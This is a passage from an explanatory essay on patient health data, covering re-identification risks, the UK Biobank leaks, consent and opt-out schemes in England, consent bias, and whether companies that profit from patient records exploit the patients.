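With coarse data, by contrast, Hayes's estimate of how many people are unique is too low. If the file gives only the year of birth, his round numbers put about 50 Americans in each combination, so almost nobody should be unique. Golle found that 0.2 per cent were, which is roughly half a million people. People are spread unevenly across the combinations, so some contain only one person even when the average is 50. When the file gives the full date of birth, the risk also rises rapidly after the age of 50, so Golle urges much greater care with the medical data of elderly people.

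### Re-identifying health records today

Partly because of Sweeney's work, American privacy rules now generally keep exact birth dates and precise locations out of shared medical data. But hospital records contain many other details that could identify a patient, and Behre and colleagues include the date of admission, length of stay, diagnosis and treating physician among them. Identifying details are even harder to remove from doctors' notes. *TIDE 2.0* is a program that replaces names in clinical notes with invented ones, but its developers warn that combinations of age, date and location can still identify people. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) adds occupation, family relationships and medical history, and notes that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups.

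Linking records can also put patients' privacy at risk. To combine a patient's records from several sources without using names, organisations often turn details such as first initial, surname, sex and date of birth into a coded token. Two people called J. Doe who share a sex and a date of birth get the same token. If the data also include the district where each of them lives, an attacker can decode the token by searching a voter register for namesakes who share a date of birth and live in those same districts.

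Eliazar, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried this on American voter lists in *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies*. For commonly used tokens, the attack typically identified under 1 per cent of people in datasets of less than a million, but 10 to 20 per cent in datasets of 250 million. Unlike in the birth-date calculation, the risk grows with the size of the dataset, because bigger groups of namesakes have more distinctive sets of districts. The figures exclude anyone identifiable from sex, birth year and area alone, so this risk adds to the one already described. Better token design can avoid it. In a sample of 25 million, one badly designed token exposed 45 per cent of people, while another, made from full name, birth date and full postal code, exposed practically nobody. Three of the five authors work for HealthVerity, a health data company that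 may benefit from the recommendation of better tokens, though the attack itself is bad publicity for the industry.

#### The UK Biobank leaks

In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had accidentally put UK Biobank data online dozens of times. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 volunteers. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026) describes a test in which a reporter, with one volunteer's agreement, found her hospital diagnoses from her month and year of birth and details of a major operation. Hundreds of people in a file that size must share her month and year of birth, so the reporter needed the details of the operation to single her out.

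Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, replied to the volunteers in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that there was no evidence of anyone "being unwillingly identified" in 14 years, and that the test had worked only because the woman supplied the matching details herself. Rocher and Morley answer in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that records in such datasets are often unique, and that British guidance treats data as personal if someone could re-identify the people they describe using public resources and standard investigative techniques.

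Collins is right that identifying one willing volunteer does not prove that strangers can identify half a million people. But relatives, colleagues and former partners often know when someone was born and what operations they have had, and they do not need that person's permission to look. The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who secretly looked up a neighbour's diagnosis would have no reason to report it.

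A month later, according to the British technology minister, several sellers were advertising the details of all 500,000 volunteers on Alibaba's shopping platforms in China (Carey, 2026, *Half a million UK Biobank volunteers' medical information leaked*). UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It banned the researchers and institutions responsible and suspended access to its research platform. By November it was preparing to restore access in stages, with stricter checks on researchers' identity, qualifications and handling of data (Caixin, 2026, *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*).

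It is uncertain how often people re-identify real patients. Behre and colleagues found so few published attempts on patient data that they had to widen their search to other kinds of data. UK Biobank's investigators concluded that "hard evidence" on the risk was lacking and proposed commissioning research on it. The calculations show that many records are vulnerable, but neither they nor the few known attacks show how many people are trying to re-identify patients.

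### Why ignorance puts patients at a disadvantage

The gallbladder patient does not understand surgery, but she knows she is having an operation. She can ask questions, get a second opinion or refuse, and she will probably notice if the wound becomes infected. If she does not know that a company has the recording, she cannot ask how it is used, get independent advice, refuse or notice if it is misused.

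Patients who do not know about a use of their data cannot object to it or avoid it, for example by opting out or choosing a hospital with stricter rules. Rocher and Morley recall that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank has rejected claims that such a network got access. Either way, many volunteers would presumably have wanted to refuse such a project, and they could do so only if they heard of it.

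Breaches are also unusually hard to notice, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Patients in Sweden and Norway can look up who has opened their records. That would not have helped the UK Biobank volunteers, because the researchers who leaked their data had approved access. The volunteers had to rely on UK Biobank or the press to tell them. UK Biobank's investigators admitted that it had taken "too long" to contact them, and UK Biobank is still trying to obtain contact details for all of them. These volunteers had knowingly signed up for research, whereas patients whose records a hospital reuses may not even know which organisation to ask.

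Patients who do not know how their data are used cannot seek redress for misuse. To complain or sue, they have to know that something happened and who did it, and usually have to connect it with some harm. An employer who rejects an applicant after seeing a leaked diagnosis, for example, is unlikely to tell the applicant why.

Zwitter remarks that the disadvantage concerns both knowledge and free will. Patients who lack the knowledge lose choices they would otherwise have, while the collector and the utiliser keep theirs. Ignorance does not always put patients at a disadvantage relative to those parties, because when nobody can foresee a use, the hospital is as ignorant as the patient. The imbalance begins when a data utiliser thinks of the new use and nobody tells the patient. Similarly, a patient who cannot judge a risk is much better off if someone independent can judge it for her.

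### What if the project is harmless?

The study by Maris and colleagues was part of a Dutch project, LEAPfROG, that uses hospital, general practice and pharmacy records to learn which drugs injure the kidneys of people with chronic kidney disease. If a patient never hears of the project, nobody identifies her, and the results spare other people kidney damage, it is hard to see how not knowing about it has harmed her.

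A patient who does not know that her records were used in a harmless kidney study has not lost health, money or privacy as a result. But if nobody tells her about research on her records, she also will not know about a careless study that leaves her file online, or one that she would find repugnant. She cannot choose to be ignorant only of the harmless projects, and the people who assure her that a project is harmless are often the people running it. Her ignorance therefore leaves her in a worse position than a patient who is told, even if no project ever harms her.

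Asking only whether a use of data is harmless can also be too narrow a test. Analysts can learn uncomfortable things about a group without identifying any of its members, which Zwitter discusses as a problem of group privacy. If a study links a disease to a small community, an insurer might use the result against members whose records the study never used. A patient from that community could reasonably want a say in how her record is used, even if it stayed anonymous.

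A bolder version of the objection is that patients have a duty to share their data, so they lose nothing they were entitled to withhold. The ethicist Müller, whose argument Maris and colleagues summarise, rejects this. Sharing data is unlike rescuing someone in immediate danger, because it involves no direct encounter with that person. The risks of sharing fall unequally on people and are more immediate than the benefits. Health data also remain personal even though public institutions help to produce them. The point about risk is less persuasive for a well-protected kidney study than for a commercial project with vague aims. Even if patients did have a duty to share, it would surely be a duty to support worthwhile research, and they would need to know about the research to judge whether it was worthwhile.

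Telling people how their data may be used need not ruin useful projects. Before asking about trust, the interviewers in Quebec told everyone that researchers could use their data without their knowledge or consent. More than 80 per cent still had high trust in researchers from public organisations, but only 40 per cent had high trust in those from private ones.

The objection does succeed against the demand that every patient know about every use. Participants in the Dutch workshops worried about burdening patients with repeated requests, especially for research that brings them no direct benefit. In the Quebec survey, 75 per cent thought a secure website would be a good way to inform them, and a website would let people look when they wanted to. A patient who could easily have looked up the kidney study and never bothered has little to complain about, though this does not settle how much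 the holders of data must disclose.

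## Can consent make up for the imbalance?

Suppose the hospital tells the gallbladder patient that a software company wants her recording, explains the known risks, and asks whether she agrees. She now knows about the use and can refuse it, which seems to remove her disadvantage. Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, similarly describes informed consent as having a choice about taking part, adequate information and no undue influence. But hospitals and health services ask for permission in several ways, and what patients can decide varies widely among them.

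### Forms of consent

With specific consent, the patient agrees to one described project, such as software that rates surgical technique, and anyone with another purpose has to ask again. With broad consent, she agrees to a range of future research, perhaps any study of digestive disease that an ethics committee approves. She cannot know the projects in advance, so she is choosing an institution and its rules. With dynamic consent, she uses a website or app to see new requests as they arrive, answer them one by one or through general preferences, and change her mind. Under an opt-out, the hospital may use her record unless she objects.

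An opt-out counts as consent only in a weak sense, because patients who have never heard of it have not agreed to anything. Those who know about it and do nothing may well be content.

All of these arrangements have difficulty with unknown future uses. For example, a company may discover years later that bleeding on old surgical videos predicts a clotting disorder. Specific consent protects the patient well, since the company would have to ask her before looking for signs of the disorder in her video. By then she may have moved or died, and contacting thousands of patients is expensive, so some worthwhile studies would never happen. Broad consent lets the company go ahead if the project fits the terms. Agreeing to this can be reasonable, because people also give solicitors and fund managers authority over decisions they cannot foresee. However, they usually set limits and can take the authority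 back. A form that permits "future research" without limits or a way to withdraw gives the patient very little to decide. An opt-out has the same weakness, and many patients never see a form.

Dynamic consent seems better in principle. However, the hospital can ask a patient about a file only if it knows whose file it is, so it has to keep a key linking files to patients, which makes full anonymity impossible. Patients also have to read the requests. Participants in the public deliberation reported in NHS England's *Cohort 3* (2025) wanted a compromise, with a single choice for people who prefer one, more detailed choices for others, and an occasional reminder of what they had chosen.

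Pressure to consent depends less on the form of consent than on when and where someone asks. A patient who signs a form on the morning of her operation needs the surgeon's help within the hour. She may wonder whether refusing would make her a nuisance, even if nobody threatens her. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon et al., 2026) reports that members of the British public in focus groups wanted a consent process without emotional pressure, with time to think and a chance to withdraw later. A hospital can offer this by having someone who is not treating the patient ask her after she has recovered. This works for a patient who has her gallbladder removed, but a patient with kidney failure or schizophrenia may never stop needing the hospital.

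None of the four forms of consent does much to protect relatives. Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, is caused by a single faulty gene, and each child of a carrier has a one in two chance of inheriting it. If a mother who carries the gene agrees to share her genetic results and someone identifies her, that person also learns that her daughter may have inherited it, though nobody asked the daughter. Requiring relatives to agree too would give each of them a veto over the mother's own record.

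Refusing consent also does not protect a patient from what other people's records reveal about people like her. An insurer could still use a study of her community against her. A rule limiting what insurers may do with such results might help her, but more consent forms would not.

### The care.data scheme

In the 2010s, England tried to collect general practice records nationally while offering patients little more than an opt-out and a leaflet. The Health and Social Care Act of 2012 created an Information Centre that could collect the medical information of every NHS patient in England. Hospital data already went to a central body, but general practitioners (GPs) kept their own records. *“You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data”* (Sterckx, Rakic and colleagues, 2015) describes the plan, called care.data. Each month a computer service would extract coded information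 on referrals, prescriptions and other clinical matters from GP records, but not doctors' free text. It would also take each patient's NHS number, date of birth, postcode and gender so the Centre could link GP and hospital records.

NHS England wanted the data to do research, plan services and track the spread of disease. Many doctors shared those aims. The Royal College of General Practitioners still called the project "vitally important" in December 2014, well into the controversy.

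In early 2014 NHS England sent every household a leaflet that looked like junk mail, and many people threw it away unread. One person commented on the scheme's website that they had nearly thrown it out with a takeaway menu. Another wrote, "You hoped we would sleep walk into accepting the collection of our data", which Sterckx and colleagues used as the title of their paper.

Patients who did read the leaflet could opt out, but only because the health secretary had offered to let them, since the Act gave them no right to do so. The Act required GPs to hand over the data when the Centre asked, and it overrode the main parts of data protection law that might have let patients object. The data protection regulator said it could not regulate the minister's offer. In O'Shea's republican terms, patients could refuse only for as long as the minister was willing to let them.

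GPs were caught between the Centre and their patients. One in Oxford threatened to opt out every patient on his list. When the magazine *Pulse* surveyed more than 400 GPs, 31 per cent said they would opt their patients out if the scheme did not become opt-in, although doing so would have been unlawful. In July 2014, the British Medical Association voted for an opt-in scheme and against selling the data for profit.

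Sterckx and colleagues also read 201 comments on the scheme's website, and comments by 85 people on two articles in the *Guardian*. They found seven kinds of complaint:

- too little openness about the scheme
- threats to confidentiality and privacy
- the opt-out itself
- damage to trust in GPs and the health service
- the taking of something that belonged to patients
- commercial use
- uses that conflicted with a patient's moral values

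People who comment online are not typical patients, and the team did not count how common each complaint was. But only some of the complaints concern leaks, so even a perfectly secure database might not have resolved the others. Many commenters wanted to contribute to the common good and resented feeling manipulated into it.

The government postponed the extraction to autumn 2014 and then planned to begin in a few trial areas. Parliament meanwhile allowed data to be released only for health care, adult social care and "the promotion of health". That seemed to exclude life insurers who wanted the data to set their terms, but not drug companies. In June 2014 an official report described worrying misuse of hospital data by the Centre's predecessor, and this made assurances about the new scheme harder to believe. medConfidential dates care.data to 2013–2016. NHS England closed it in July 2016,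 when the National Data Guardian published a review recommending a new opt-out.

One GP in Lancashire told *Pulse* that most patients were happy to join at first because they thought emergency doctors would see their records, but wanted to withdraw once they heard about non-medical staff and drug research. In NHS England's deliberation a decade later, learning more tended to make people more comfortable. Both accounts can be right, because the Lancashire patients had a short conversation about who might see their records, while NHS England's main group spent 18 hours learning about safeguards and benefits as well as risks. What people choose once informed therefore depends partly on who informs them and what they hear.

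### The national opt-out

The current opt-out began on 25 May 2018. NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-Out open data dashboard* says it records that a patient does not want confidential information about them shared for purposes beyond their own care. It replaced an earlier "type 2" opt-out, which stopped the Information Centre from passing data on. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices* explains that a "type 1" opt-out stops data from leaving the GP practice, except for the patient's care. Where the national opt-out applies, NHS Digital removes the patient's entire record before releasing a dataset. The opt-out has exceptions for legal requirements, court orders and overriding public interest.

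According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, 3,619,104 people had opted out by November 2024, or 5.40 per cent of those registered with a GP. By 31 May 2026 the rate was 5.62 per cent. Most of these opt-outs date from 2021, when the NHS made another attempt to collect GP records, called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. In a letter to MPs, the health minister James Frith said that the 2021 scheme had raised the rate from below 1 per cent to above 5 per cent.

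Frith's letter, dated 21 August 2026, also reported about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months. He was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir", which supplies the Federated Data Platform, and about how that mistrust might affect people's willingness to share data. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, puts the increase at about 0.1 per cent of England's population. Frith blamed media interest rather than anything the platform had done. DAUK, the doctors' association that opposes the contract, agrees that trust has suffered but blames the decision to give Palantir such a large role.

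The link to Palantir is plausible. In May 2026 Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* asked 1,279 British adults about recent news. A third remembered stories about Palantir. Of those, 41 per cent said the stories made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29 per cent said the stories did not. News about UK Biobank had no clear effect. But the 41 per cent amounts to about one in seven of all the adults surveyed, and a far smaller share of people has actually opted out.

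Opinion polls have predicted far more opt-outs before than actually followed. In a YouGov poll published by the campaign group Foxglove (2023), 48 per cent of English adults who had not opted out said they were likely to if a private company ran the platform. Foxglove calculated that this would mean more than 20 million people. According to Frith, the announcement in 2023 led to about 20,000 opt-outs. Many people probably never heard the news, did not know how to opt out or did not care enough to do so, so the low number does not show that they approved.

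The official opt-out rate is a doubtful measure of what patients want. In the survey by Understanding Patient Data, 36 per cent did not know they could opt out, and another 21 per cent were unsure. A further 27 per cent believed they already had, but the official rate is only 5.62 per cent, which suggests that about four in five of them were wrong. Millions of people may therefore think they have refused uses of their records that are going ahead. The survey covered the whole United Kingdom and the official rate only England, and some people may have had a type 1 opt-out in mind, but these differences could hardly explain a gap of 21 points.

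### Who would patients share with?

A single yes or no to all secondary use is a crude choice, because people's willingness to share depends on who would receive their data. *Health data sharing in Germany* (Kühnel and Wilke, 2025) reports a telephone survey of 1,004 adults from December 2023. Interviewers asked whether people would share their data anonymously for medical research with five kinds of organisation. About 57 per cent would share with health insurers, 43 per cent with public research institutions and 29 per cent with private ones. Half were unwilling to share with small and medium-sized companies, and 66 per cent were unwilling to share with technology companies such as Google or Apple.

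The insurers' first place is surprising because people elsewhere often worry about insurers seeing their records. Most Germans belong to public insurers, which already hold their billing data and cannot charge sick members more. The result may not hold in countries where insurers set prices by risk. Kühnel and Wilke also warn that positive wording and online recruitment probably contributed to an earlier finding that eight in ten Germans were willing to share their data.

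Complete anonymity mattered to 79 per cent of respondents, and 76 per cent wanted to hear if researchers discovered an illness they did not know they had. Many therefore had wishes that conflict in practice, because researchers cannot warn someone they cannot identify. A consent form that offers both without explaining the conflict would mislead people.

The British focus groups help explain such differences. Kuo and colleagues gave 41 people three scenarios. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study that needed limited data for a clear purpose. They were more uneasy about a general research database raised during a mental health consultation with a GP. They were most cautious about a request to parents for a child's data, which involved companies and transfers abroad. The scenarios differed in several ways at once, so they cannot show how much of the caution was due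 to companies. Most participants came through a register of research volunteers, so they were probably more willing than average to help. Participants accepted profit under certain conditions, and one had no concerns about companies making money "as long as patients benefit".

Participants in NHS England's deliberation also distinguished between research and running the health service. Of the main group, 77 per cent considered planning and improving services an acceptable use of patients' data. The final recommendations would end the opt-out for those purposes but keep it for research. People from marginalised groups were more reluctant. Transgender people, sex workers and survivors of domestic abuse particularly feared misuse, and some of the people consulted separately wanted to keep the opt-out for planning too. A majority with little to fear from a leak may easily give up a choice that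 matters a great deal to someone hiding from a violent partner.

### Do patients have a duty to take part?

If patients ought to let researchers use their records anyway, it might not matter much that consent works badly. Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian have argued for such a duty, and Ploug sets out their case in order to reject it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. When an action costs someone little and greatly benefits someone else, they ought to do it. Research on health records can bring large benefits, so patients ought to take part if the cost is small.
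2. The cost is small, because the main risk is a loss of privacy and that risk is minimal.
3. Asking for consent can distort research, since the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and distorted results can harm patients.
4. Participation should therefore be compulsory when the benefits are significant and the risks are minimal. Ethics committees should normally allow such research without consent, and a national authority could exempt riskier projects too.

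The argument's appeal comes from Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child and would only get their trousers muddy. Ploug objects that Singer's principle concerns preventing harm, whereas the argument's first premise covers any large benefit. Nobody has a duty, for example, to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is already having fun in the pond.

This objection is easy to meet by limiting the premise to research that prevents serious harm. Ploug's next point, that any one patient's record is unlikely to save anyone, is harder to answer. Much research confirms what doctors already know, finds nothing or leads to a treatment that few can afford. Ploug adds that people who want to prevent harm could do so more reliably by donating blood or money. That is less persuasive, because sharing a record takes so little effort that a patient could easily do both.

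Philosophers also disagree about what rescue requires. Patricia Greenspan thinks a strict duty arises only when someone comes across a victim and no one else can help. Otherwise, people have an "imperfect" duty, which means they must help others but may largely choose whom and how. Ploug thinks taking part in research is an imperfect duty. Such a duty is a reason for patients to consent, but it does not entitle a hospital to decide for them.

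Greenspan allows the state to organise people's duties to help, mainly through taxes. A defender of compulsory participation could reply that records are like taxes, which has some force for a public cancer registry but less for a company developing a product for sale. Around a quarter of the main group in NHS England's deliberation believed there was a strong case against any opt-out, because people who receive free care should let the service use their data. This argument is based on fairness rather than a duty to rescue, and it is more convincing when the benefits return to the service the patients use.

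To support the second premise, Mann and colleagues cite American figures that put a person's chance of being affected by a breach at a provider at 0.02 per cent per year. If that rate held steady, the chance over 80 years would be 1 − 0.9998⁸⁰, or about 1.6 per cent. The figures leave out breaches that affected fewer than 500 people and include many that had nothing to do with research, so the risk from research could be higher or lower.

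Ploug's main reply is that leaks are not the only harm. A breach can cause shame and anxiety even if no one exploits the data. Research can also stigmatise groups, turn ordinary traits into medical problems and widen inequalities in treatment. In studies that Ploug cites, between 12 and 15 per cent of patients withheld information from health staff because of privacy worries. Those worries were about health records in general, so the figures do not show how many patients would withhold information because of research. But if compulsory research made even a few more people hide symptoms, it would harm their care and make their records less reliable for researchers.

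#### How large is consent bias?

The third premise concerns consent bias, the error that occurs when people who share their records differ from those who do not. Ploug replies that the mere possibility of bias is a weak reason to make sharing compulsory, especially since consent also helps people trust researchers and protects values that an ethics committee may overlook.

The possible error depends heavily on how many people are missing. Let r be the share of patients missing from the data, p the rate of a disease among those who remain, and q the rate among those who are missing. Then:

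true rate − recorded rate = r × (q − p)

Suppose 10 per cent of the remaining patients have a disease and 20 per cent of the missing ones do. If 5.62 per cent of patients are missing, as under the English opt-out in May, the true rate is 10.6 per cent, and a recorded rate of 10 per cent would seldom mislead researchers badly. If a third are missing, the true rate is 13.3 per cent. NHS Digital tells researchers how many patients it has removed, so they know the proportion missing and can work out how large the error could be.

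A small r can still distort results when a disease is rare and people have reason to hide it. Suppose one person in a thousand has the disease and 40 per cent of those patients opt out, while the overall opt-out rate stays at 5.62 per cent. In a population of a million, the data would cover 943,800 people, 600 of them with the disease. Researchers would find 6.4 cases per 10,000 instead of 10.

In 2009 Kho and colleagues reviewed 17 studies in which researchers had asked patients for permission to use their medical records. About two-thirds had agreed. Those who agreed often differed from the rest in age, sex, income or health, but the differences varied in direction and size, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, 2024) examined how opt-out rates in England varied by age, sex, region and deprivation around the time of the 2021 scheme, and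 used hypothetical examples to explore the consequences. These examples show how bias could arise but do not measure how much there is.

medConfidential's *GPDOO numbers* (2026) argues that opt-outs from sharing GP data have had no material effect. If they had, researchers using the national pandemic dataset would have noticed and "shouted any such findings from the rooftops". Silence is not very good evidence, because a missing group can distort results without anyone noticing. But the people who want to abolish a choice ought to show that it does serious harm, and for an opt-out rate near 5 per cent they have not done so. The case against requiring everyone to opt in is considerably stronger, since far more records would be missing.

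### What a patient's permission leaves unchanged

Consent can make a use of data permissible, which is a good reason to ask for it. If the gallbladder patient understands the company's project and freely agrees to it, she cannot fairly complain that the company used her recording for that project. But once she has agreed, the company has the file and decides how to work with it, while she depends on the company to keep to the terms. If she withdraws, the hospital can stop sending recordings, but it cannot remove what the company's engineers have already learned. One focus group participant pointed out that even if a company deletes the original data, "the data that will be generated from that data may continue to exist".

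The recent opt-outs in England affected their apparent target even less. According to a ministerial answer published by UK Parliament (2026), the national opt-out does not currently apply to any product on the Federated Data Platform, in most cases because staff use the products for patients' direct care. A patient who opted out because of Palantir has withdrawn her record from research, including university studies she might have supported, but her hospital can still process it with Palantir's software.

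Patients can also object to the platform under data protection law, and *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people had done so by September. The law lets a data controller continue if it can show compelling reasons, so the organisation that wants to use the data makes the first decision on each objection.

Refusal has had more influence when many people refused together. The technology news site DIGIT reported that NHS Digital put its GP data scheme on hold, with "no new date for implementation", after more than a million people opted out within a month in 2021 and doctors' leaders asked for time to inform patients. It is impossible to say how much the opt-outs contributed to that decision, but a health service that needs nearly everyone's records cannot easily ignore a million refusals. If the gallbladder patient refuses on her own, however, the company loses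 only one recording and can ask the next patient.

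## Is it unfair when others profit from patients' data?

Suppose the gallbladder patient agrees to the company's project, and the company earns millions from the resulting software while she gets nothing. Nobody deceived her and she is no worse off, but she may still feel that the company took advantage of her. Her complaint is about exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone. Unlike domination, it concerns what the company gained from her rather than what it could do to her.

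### Exploitation with consent

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that one person can exploit another who agrees to the deal and gains from it. A standard example is a tow truck owner who demands £1,000 from a driver stuck in a blizzard, for a job that usually costs £100. The driver understands the terms and accepts them, but only because paying is better than freezing. Most people think the owner behaved badly, even though the driver is far better off than if left in the snow.

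Wertheimer thinks the owner does wrong by taking more than a fair share of the gains from the exchange. He holds that a fair price is roughly what a competitive market would set. Robert Goodin focuses instead on the driver's need. In his view, people exploit someone when they press an advantage over them despite a weakness that should have made them hold back.

These accounts can conflict. An hour before a patient's surgery, a hospital might offer her a generous sum for her recording. The price may be fair, but the hospital is still using her dependence on it. Someone who trades a year of sleep data for a cheap gadget is under no pressure, but the company may keep nearly all the gains.

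Wertheimer also discussed the "nonworseness claim", which raises the question of how an expensive rescue can be worse than no rescue if the truck's owner could have stayed at home without wronging anyone. One answer is that people who choose to deal with others take on a duty to deal fairly, much as people who choose to become parents take on a duty to feed their children. This answer fits the software company, which had no duty to build anything. Another answer is that the owner was never free to leave someone to freeze. This one fits a hospital, or a government that already pays for someone's treatment.

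### Ownership, and the cases of Moore and Lacks

*Patient data for commercial companies?* (Winkler, Jungkunz and colleagues, 2023) argues that patients in publicly funded health care have a right to decide who collects, processes and passes on their data, but no right to a share of the profits. The public paid for the clinics, staff and tests that produced the data, so the data should be a public resource. On this view, patients do not own their data, and a company that uses the data without paying them is not like someone who rents out a stranger's car. Doctors and hospitals do not own the data either, because they make records as part of their job, with help from technicians and laboratory staff and mostly with public money.

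Patients can have a right to control their data without a right to profit from it. The gallbladder patient could then refuse the company for any reason, but could not demand payment for agreeing. Other rights have similar limits. Voters may stay at home but may not sell their votes, and in nearly every country people may give away a kidney but not sell it.

The argument from public funding is less convincing. It shows that the public has a claim to the data, but patients could have one too. It also does not cover people who pay for their own care, and Winkler and colleagues limit their argument to the public sector.

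The best-known court case on this question concerned tissue. In 1976, doctors at UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles removed the spleen of John Moore, who had a rare leukaemia. According to Moore's lawsuit, his doctor, David Golde, had already planned to use part of the spleen for research. For seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood and other samples, believing that his treatment required it. Golde and a colleague used his cells to create a cell line, which the university patented. Golde received 75,000 shares in a biotechnology company that wanted access to the cell line.

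In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that Moore could not sue for theft of his property. The judges worried that such claims would threaten researchers who had received cells in good faith. However, they let him sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests. Justice Stanley Mosk dissented because he thought this did not protect patients enough, since a patient who learns of the doctor's interest can refuse but cannot make consent conditional on a share of the profits. Mosk thus objected to the division between control and profit that Winkler and colleagues defend.

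In 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer without telling her, so she had no chance to refuse. She died that year. The cells became HeLa, the first human cell line to keep multiplying in the laboratory. Companies have sold HeLa cells and related products for decades, while some of her descendants could not afford health insurance.

Henrietta Lacks's estate sued the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher in 2021 for unjust enrichment, which means profiting at someone's expense in a way the law should undo. The parties settled in August 2023 on confidential terms. In 2024 a federal judge let a similar case against Ultragenyx proceed, and the estate also sued Novartis and Viatris. Novartis settled in early 2026, again confidentially. A private settlement does not establish that a company owed anything, so other patients can learn little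 about their own rights from these agreements.

Both cases concern tissue, and a court could treat data differently. But Lacks's family has also had a dispute about data. In 2013, researchers published the genome of HeLa cells without asking her relatives, although it reveals something about their genes too. The US National Institutes of Health then agreed with the family that researchers would have to apply for access and that family members would help review the applications, which gave the family some control but no money.

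Moore's and Lacks's cells were very unusual, and each cell line was valuable by itself. It is hard to say what a patient has contributed through an ordinary medical record, because the record is not valuable by itself.

### What one record contributes

Winkler and colleagues examine whether patients could claim a share of the profits for their effort or their contribution. They find little extra effort, since staff record the data during treatment anyway and patients spend time only on deciding whether to consent. The claim based on contribution is harder to dismiss, because the product could not exist without the data. They reply that data rarely earn money until a company has done a great deal of work, and that the data are a public resource in any case.

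There is a further difficulty, which a made-up example can show. Suppose the company's software would be worth £10 million if it made no statistical errors, and loses value in proportion to its errors. Errors of this kind typically shrink with the square root of the number of recordings, n, so let:

value = £10 million × (1 − 1/√n)

| Recordings | Value of the whole database | Average per recording | Value of one more recording |
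|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £9 million | £90,000 | about £5,000 |
| 10,000 | £9.9 million | £990 | £5 |
| 1,000,000 | £9.99 million | £9.99 | half a penny |

With a million recordings, the database is worth almost £10 million, but losing any one recording would cost the company half a penny. If it paid each patient that amount, it would spend £5,000 in total. A competitive market would set a similar price, because the company can always ask someone else. Half a penny may therefore be fair by Wertheimer's standard. That is hard to accept, because the company would have had no product if none of the patients had supplied recordings.

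The Shapley value is a rule economists use to divide joint gains. Each party receives the average of what it adds on joining a project, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. Suppose the company and each of the million patients are separate parties, and nobody gains anything until the company joins. The company then gets about £9.98 million and each patient about a penny, because in most orders hundreds of thousands of patients join before the company does.

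If all the patients count as a single party, the same rule splits the gains equally between them and the company, which gives each patient about £5. The recordings are the same, but the patients' share is about 500 times larger because the company cannot replace all the patients at once. Patients therefore have a strong claim based on contribution when a million of them act together, but only a weak one individually.

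The example leaves out the hospital and the surgeons, who would also have claims. It also wrongly treats all recordings as interchangeable. If only a hundred people have a disease, each record matters a great deal and the company has nobody else to ask. Those patients have a much better case for individual payment than the gallbladder patient does.

### Need and reciprocity

Some patients cannot afford a treatment that their own data helped to create. Their complaint is serious, but it is mainly about access to health care. A patient with the same illness needs the treatment just as much, even if nobody used their records. Need is therefore a reason to make the treatment affordable for everyone, rather than to reward those who supplied data. Need also limits what a hospital may ask of people who depend on it, as Goodin's account implies.

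Reciprocity is a more promising ground. In *Trust and trade*, Sagkriotis (2026) defines it as the expectation that value from patients' data returns to patients or society in a meaningful way, usually collectively. Nobody has to work out what each record was worth. A company that profits from the data benefits from a health service that patients and taxpayers sustain, so it should contribute to that service too.

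A company might say that it already gives something back by paying taxes and making useful products. Winkler and colleagues accept that a product can count as a return, provided it improves care and the health service can afford it. A hospital that supplies the recordings and then has to pay an inflated price for the software has reason to feel cheated. It is much less clear how large the return should be. Sagkriotis wants companies to reinvest "a defined proportion" of the commercial value but does not say what proportion, and admits that the fair value of data is hard to define.

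Winkler and colleagues conclude that companies have no moral right to patients' data, but that there are good reasons to give them access on certain conditions:

- The research must aim to improve health or health care, which rules out marketing.
- Patients can accept or refuse use by companies separately from other research.
- Companies get access on equal terms, without exclusive deals.
- They keep the data secure and account publicly for what they do with them.
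- They document what they give back, and charge fair prices for the products.
- The health system that supplied the data gets preferential access to those products.

Giving patients a separate choice about commercial research could matter a great deal. Winkler and colleagues cite a representative German study in which 97 per cent would support academic research with their data, but only 17 per cent would support commercial research. In a British study, however, 44 per cent of those unwilling to share their data with companies accepted commercial research if the research would not otherwise happen.

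The conditions are sensible, but their enforcement looks weak. Winkler and colleagues would temporarily bar companies that overcharge from using more data, but they advise against legal sanctions because they expect public pressure to be enough for most companies. Public pressure works only when the public knows what companies are doing, and much of the trade in medical records takes place without the public seeing it.

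### Primary care records in Canada

In *The Primary Care Medical Record Industry in Canada*, Spithoff, Vesely and colleagues (2025) studied this trade by interviewing 19 people connected with the industry and reading 22 public documents, most of them from the companies. They found two data brokers, companies that collect and sell information, that each claimed access to between one and two million patients' records.

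One broker obtained records from another company's chain of for-profit clinics. A subsidiary de-identified the records, and the broker analysed them for clients. An employee of the broker said that more than 90 per cent of requests for these data came from drug companies. The companies wanted evidence for regulators, but they also wanted to know things such as why one doctor in a hospital did not prescribe a drug that three colleagues did. A chain was a convenient supplier because one agreement could cover dozens of clinics.

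The other broker owned the clinics itself. A drug company paid it to run an algorithm that searched the records for patients who might qualify for the company's treatment. Numbers replaced names during the search, but the broker then re-identified the patients and sent their doctors a list with recommendations. The doctors were paid to review it. The recommendations did not name a drug, but an employee said that for many of the conditions there was "probably just one drug" available. If the broker found too few patients, the drug company could cut its funding the next quarter.

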